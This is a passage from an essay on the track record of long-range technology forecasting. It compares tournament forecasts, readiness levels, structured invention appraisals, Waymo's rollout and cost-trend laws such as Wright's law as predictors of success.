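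A simpler explanation may cover more of the cases. Engineers can shrink a device that stores or sends information a millionfold and it will still do its job, usually faster and more cheaply. But passengers weigh what they did in 1967, a shell has to hit as hard as before, and a drug has to work in the same human body. Physical technologies can improve greatly, as solar panels have, but engineers usually can't make them cheaper by shrinking what they act on.

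### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Forecasters in recent tournaments state their odds, whereas Kahn and Wiener left readers to guess what odds they meant by "very likely". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier contests) answered questions about dangers to humanity and technologies that might affect those dangers.

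One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The superforecasters put the chance of a win by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so this result alone cannot show that the superforecasters were miscalibrated. It does favour the experts' forecast of 8.6% over theirs, by nearly four to one. In a public disagreement at about the same time, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance at 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it above 16%, so they weren't close to expecting it either.

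Other forecasts also underestimated progress in AI. On four questions about AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the tournament's superforecasters had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. In another contest in 2021, forecasters competing for cash prizes predicted that the best program would solve 12.7% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It solved 50.3%. But these questions are closely related. Underestimating the pace of AI would make the forecasts wrong on all of them, so these errors are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

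The tournament's forecasters erred in the opposite direction on physical technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to multiply faster than they did.

Together with the older lists, this makes the high scores for information technology look less like evidence of skill. Over the past sixty years, most of what people imagined computers and networks doing has come true. A forecaster who always predicted success would therefore have scored well, while those who predicted failure, as O'Hanlon did for battlefield imagery, would have scored badly. For machines that move, heat or heal things, always predicting failure would often have worked better.

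### What the scores leave out

An accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for old forecasts that would show how well long-range forecasting works, and concluded that he could learn very little from them. His main complaint about comparison is that nobody in 1967 produced a baseline for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, either by asking ordinary educated people or by extending past trends in a straight line. Their 45% could therefore be impressive or dismal. The mental health panel can be compared with a coin toss only because its forecasters had to choose between yes and no.

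Many forecasts are also too vague to score. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" by about 1975, without saying how often a reliable forecast may be wrong. It expected a central store of data with "wide access" by about the 1980s, which could mean thousands of users or billions, and the date when the forecast came true differs by decades depending on which is meant. "General immunization" might mean one vaccine against everything or many vaccines in wide use, and on the second reading the "not yet" in the table above becomes a success. The people who score such forecasts know how things turned out, so they may adjust their readings without noticing, as people do when they misremember their own predictions.

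Muehlhauser also argues that even a precise forecast may be uncheckable if nobody kept the necessary statistics. He adds that forecasters rarely stated their confidence and may have had little reason to try hard. Many exercises seem to have had no concrete plan for checking the forecasts, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever checked them. Because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, one can't tell from a good score which method was responsible. Forecasts by people with different training, on different subjects, may also be a poor guide to how accurate one's own will be. Muehlhauser's foundation paid for a larger study. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report* describes it as covering forecasts about economics and population as well as technology, at ten years or more. Muehlhauser found that study difficult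 to learn from too.

These objections seriously weaken any claim that long-range forecasts are 45% or 76% accurate in general. They weaken comparisons within one list less, because every forecast on the list had the same forecasters and the same judges. Kahn and Wiener's ranking and the gap between information and physical technologies are therefore more reliable than the overall accuracy figures.

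No method of scoring a list of forecasts can account for inventions that nobody put on the list. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and point out that a missed weapon can hurt an army as much as a mistaken forecast. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) reported that forecasters of the period admitted their forecasts could miss basic breakthroughs, such as atomic fission. Gordon and Helmer admitted this too, and tried to get around it by asking their science panel which inventions the world most needed. Their 136 entries for science, automation, space and weapons still omit magnetic resonance imaging, the DNA-copying method that modern genetics relies on, and the form of encryption that protects internet payments, although all three were working within about twenty years.

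In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke drew up two lists. One held things people had expected for centuries, including aeroplanes, submarines and robots, but also invisibility, levitation and immortality. The other held things that had taken everyone by surprise, among them X-rays, radio, photography, sound recording, nuclear energy, the dating of ancient objects and the discovery of what the stars are made of. Comte had wrongly labelled that last discovery impossible. Most of the others have no early label to score, because nobody had thought to ask whether they were possible until shortly before they appeared.

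## What predicts success better than physical possibility?

Most technologies, unlike X-rays, start as proposals. Besides asking whether a proposed technology is physically possible, a forecaster can ask whether it has a visible way to improve, how far its builders have got, how trained assessors rate it, and how its cost has changed so far. The evidence that these questions help ranges from a few examples to several thousand test forecasts.

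### A visible path of improvement

Evans wants a theory of why an invention will get better, or why it won't. He rejects two popular arguments because neither predicts anything. One is that the invention is only a toy, which people said of aeroplanes, cars and personal computers. The other is that people always say this about inventions that go on to succeed, but they also say it about inventions that stay toys.

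His example is the contrast between the Wright Flyer and the rocket pack, the Bell Rocket Belt, which burned almost a litre of fuel a second. At 0.9 litres a second, half an hour in the air takes 1,620 litres of hydrogen peroxide, which weighs about 2.3 tonnes. (Evans says almost two.) Even that is far too little, because the pack also has to hold up its fuel. With the same exhaust speed and the same 120 kilograms of pilot and empty pack as before, the rocket equation gives

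$120\times\left(e^{9.8\times1800/1200}-1\right)\approx 2.9\times10^{8}$ kilograms

or 290,000 tonnes, about the weight of a hundred Saturn V rockets.

Evans says this comparison doesn't depend on hindsight, because people knew it in 1962. That is true of the belt, since anyone could have done the calculation, but less clearly true of the Flyer. To see the Flyer's path in 1903, an observer had to expect petrol engines to keep getting lighter and more powerful. Evans, who calls that path obvious, already knows how quickly aeroplanes improved.

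He also describes paths that are harder to use. Apple's Newton, a pocket computer of the 1990s, was bound to become practical as chips improved, but its developers would have had to wait twenty years. The inventor Hiram Maxim wrote that in the late nineteenth century he had solved every problem of flight except the engine. The petrol engine later solved that problem, but Maxim could not have planned on it. Progress along a path can also stop before the technology becomes practical.

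All this is sensible, but Evans supports it with examples rather than a measure of how often the rule predicts correctly. To test the rule, someone would have to list many new technologies, record which ones had a path, and later count how many in each group succeeded. The rule also applies to a specific design rather than a goal, so the verdict on the belt does not cover packs with jet turbines.

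### Stage of demonstration

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed judging a technology by how much experience people have with it (*The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*). If nobody has shown it working in a laboratory, it is a long way off, even if the physics looks fine. If it exists only as prototypes, it is still distant. If people already use versions of it at scale and most of the remaining improvements are small, it may arrive fairly soon, provided there is demand for it.

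Electric cars were easy by this rule, because manufacturers had a century of practice with everything but the batteries and motors. Reusable rockets were fairly easy, since an experimental rocket had taken off and landed upright several times in the 1990s. Brooks called fusion reactors, flying cars and the Hyperloop very hard. These verdicts have held up well, though electric cars and reusable rockets were already in service when he gave them. He also warned that an easy technology can be slow to spread. Engineers had fully defined a new system of internet addresses by 1996, yet at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on where one measured.

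The technology readiness levels that Kott and Perconti used to grade military forecasts are a more detailed version of the same idea. NASA began developing them in the 1970s.

| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle |
| 2 | A possible use, worked out on paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept: the key step works in an experiment |
| 4 | The main parts work together in a laboratory |
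| 5 | The main parts work together in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype works where people will use the system |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The system works in regular use |

The best evidence that readiness levels predict success comes from American weapons. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) applied the levels to 23 technologies and found that the more mature ones gave products a better chance of meeting their goals. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) covered 52 weapon systems. GAO normally counts a technology as mature at level 7. Research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9% over the first full estimate in programmes that began with immature technology, compared with 4.8% in those that began with mature technology.

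Some of the gap probably reflects ambition, since a programme that needs untried technology is usually harder in other ways too and might have overspent even if its parts had been ready. The figures also measure cost growth in programmes the Pentagon had already chosen to fund, so they don't show how likely a technology at level 3 is to ever work.

The gap persists even though people know about it. A year later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that only 16% of systems had fully mature technologies when development began. In 2026 GAO reported on a fast track meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. Of 40 programmes that had joined it since 2018, 18 did so with immature technologies. GAO examined eight programmes still on the track, and seven had technologies that needed more development. Some had started below level 3, according to Army Times (2026).

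### Driverless cars

Evans and Brooks both applied their rules to driverless cars before anyone knew how the technology would turn out. In 2018, Waymo, a sister company of Google, had just begun running cars with no safety driver near Phoenix. Brooks placed this at the demonstration stage. He called the problem very hard and expected people to solve it "eventually", but more slowly than enthusiasts thought. Evans wrote in 2020 that a breakthrough in machine learning around 2013 had given developers a clear path, but that it might have run out with "10% left to go". Developers might then be in Maxim's position, waiting for an engine that nobody had invented.

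By September 2026, Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). The German version of Herger's post, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, lists Bloomberg estimates totaling at least 3,600 cars in ten of those areas. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 rides in California that month, based on the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles of territory within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

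*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California barred the cars from freeways that month after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around the police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

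Brooks's rule has held up fairly well. Waymo took about eight years to expand from a demonstration near one city to 13 metropolitan areas, while several companies had promised driverless cars for around 2020. He had even predicted trouble with temporary signs at roadworks. But "eventually" doesn't specify a date, and he got some details wrong. He expected driverless cars to need lanes or whole roads of their own, and to start in places closed to human drivers, whereas Waymo's cars share ordinary streets. His own test of success was profit, which Waymo has probably not met, since its cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

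Evans's rule did worse as a guide for 2020. An investor who sold because of his doubt would have missed most of the growth. But he had said only that the path might have ended, and whether it had depends on the goal. The path went far enough to produce a taxi that works within a mapped part of a city. Part of the last 10% is still undone for a car that can drive itself anywhere, including on freeways and through roadworks. The rule's weakness is that developers who know their next step may not know how many steps remain.

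### Structured appraisal

Evans and Brooks each judged a few famous technologies, but the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, has judged thousands of obscure ones. For a fee (about US$185 in 1995), its analysts spend five to seven hours on an inventor's idea. They rate it as very good, moderate or critically flawed on each of 37 criteria, such as production cost, likely demand and legal protection. They then use their judgment to give the idea an overall grade from A to E, which they agree on at a meeting with colleagues.

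*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the grades of 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 with what the inventors later said in a telephone survey. An idea counted as commercialised if the inventor had ever sold any of it.

| Grade | Advice | Ideas | Sold | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 20 | 71% |
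| B | Go on, but collect more data | 38 | 9 | 24% |
| C | Go on, expecting modest returns | 82 | 16 | 20% |
| D | Doubtful | 341 | 14 | 4% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1 | 1% |

If A, B and C count as predictions of success, the analysts were right about 78.9% of the ideas. Predicting failure for every idea would have been right 89.3% of the time, but it would have missed all 60 successes. The analysts picked out 45 of them. Most of the ideas they recommended failed, but 30% reached the market, nearly three times the base rate of 11%.

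Some inventions reached the market but still lost money. Among those that reached it, the median return was 26% for inventions graded A or B, −13% for those graded C and −28.5% for those graded D.

The grades predicted success less well in later years. Among 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001, 18% of those graded A to C reached the market, compared with 7% of those graded D or E. The only two ideas graded A both failed.

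One of the 37 criteria was technical feasibility, which the analysts defined as whether the technical solution was sound and complete. Åstebro and Koehler looked for the smallest set of criteria that predicted the outcomes and found four: expected profitability, the uncertainty remaining in development, whether the invention worked better than its alternatives, and whether the inventor could protect it. Feasibility was not among them. *Opportunity knocks*, another analysis of 559 inventions, found that technical feasibility affected whether inventors patented an idea but not whether they sold it. Technical performance and uncertainty did affect sales.

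This does not make feasibility irrelevant. Many of the 37 ratings rose and fell together, so a criterion can drop out of the model because others already carry its information. The analysts also reserved the grade E for ideas with obvious technical flaws that they thought nobody could correct. That is close to a feasibility label, and it worked much as in the invented examples. An E cut the chance of reaching the market from 10.7% to 1.4%. Escaping an E raised it only to 12.1%, since 59 of the other 489 ideas sold. (Some inventors may have given up because of the grade, but Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that the effect of the advice was small.)

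The analysts' main fault was overconfidence. They ranked ideas well, but a statistical model of their judgments gave probabilities that were too high and too extreme. They compared each idea with a few similar ones from their files and did not know the overall success rate until Åstebro told them in 1997. As a simple remedy, he and Koehler suggest that an organisation keep a table like the one above and use it to look up each idea's probability of success, which is 20% for an idea rated C.

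### Measured trends

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is

$Y = aX^{b}$

where $Y$ is the cost of one unit, $X$ the number made so far, $a$ the cost of the first and $b$ a negative number. Each doubling of $X$ cuts the cost by a fraction $1-2^{b}$.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated $b$ for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* For solar panels, $b$ was −0.38, which means that costs fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Costs fell 44% per doubling for transistors ($b$ = −0.85) but only 5% for wind turbines ($b$ = −0.07).

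A simpler rule, a generalised Moore's law, ignores production and assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. It gives the same forecast as Wright's law if total production grows at a steady rate. Solar production had grown at a rate of 0.318 a year. Multiplying that by the exponent in Wright's law gives $0.38\times0.318\approx0.121$, which matches the rate at which panel prices had been falling. Lafond and colleagues found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than the simpler rule, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Wright's law is still more useful to a government asking what would happen if it bought more, provided that production is what lowers the cost.

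Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simpler rule on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They put themselves at a date in the past, took the average change in cost over the previous five years, extended it by up to 20 years and compared the result with what happened. They did this 6,391 times. In their basic model the typical error, measured on the logarithm of the cost, is roughly

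$K\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}$

where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead, $m$ the number of past yearly changes used and $K$ the typical size of a year's random change. The first term grows because random shocks add up, and the second because the forecaster has misjudged the trend. With five years of data, a forecast for 20 years ahead has nine times the error of a forecast for next year. The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, though they were larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. So forecasters can state in advance how wrong they are likely to be, which no label of "possible" allows.

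Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels can now be checked. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, which points to about 30 cents in 2023. The actual price, adjusted for inflation, was around 23 cents, based on the figure in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026). That is a good result but not a severe test, because their method gives a 95% range for 2023 of about 7 cents to $1.25.

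Other forecasters have done worse. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that the large computer models used in climate policy substantially overestimated the future cost of renewable energy. Farmer and Lafond write that, for decades, experts' forecasts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

These tests are biased toward technologies that stayed in production and became cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They had collected whatever data they could find, and a product has a cost history only if somebody made it for years. The tests therefore show that an existing trend usually continues, but not how many technologies ever develop one.

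An overall cost trend can also hide parts that get cheaper at different rates. Since 1990, solar panels and the rest of a solar farm have both become about 12% cheaper each year. Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing them has not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050. Under Wright's law the solar figure is $12 to $15, because the world's solar farms cannot keep multiplying at the present rate. It is still unclear which law forecasts better.

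### Before the first prototype

All four methods need something to exist.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives for an unbuilt technology |
|---|---|---|
| Path of improvement | A working version and a known next step | "No path", whether or not one will appear |
| Stage of demonstration | A test to place on the scale | A level of 1 or 2 for nearly everything |
| Structured appraisal | A specific product and records of similar ones | Ratings that are mostly guesses |
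| Cost trend | Several years of costs, and of production for Wright's law | No forecast |

When a technology is still an idea on paper, its stage of demonstration is a poor guide to how long it will take. In 1938 the nuclear chain reaction was an idea in a patent, at about level 2, and by Brooks's rule it was a long way off. Fermi's reactor ran four years later. Fusion power was also an idea on paper in the early 1950s, and it is still in development more than seventy years later.

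Forecasters can fill in the missing inputs with assumptions. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) builds Wright's law into a method for estimating what fusion plants will cost. Using the formula requires $a$, the cost of the first plant, which nobody has built. It also requires $b$, which sets how fast costs fall as more plants are built and which an analyst has to borrow from other industries. Using the $b$ for solar panels instead of the one for wind turbines lowers the predicted cost of the hundredth plant from 72% of the first plant's cost to 17%.

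A forecaster can sometimes do better by looking at the part that is missing. If it is already on sale and getting cheaper at a steady rate $r$, the wait until its price has fallen by a factor $F$ is about

$\dfrac{\ln F}{r}$

years. Transistor prices fell at a rate of 0.50 a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, so a device that needs them ten times cheaper has to wait about five years. At the 0.10 of solar panels the wait would be 23 years. This is how someone in 1993 could have known that the Newton was too early but not hopeless. It does not work for Drexler's assembler, because what that lacks is a reliable set of chemical reactions, which has no price to follow.
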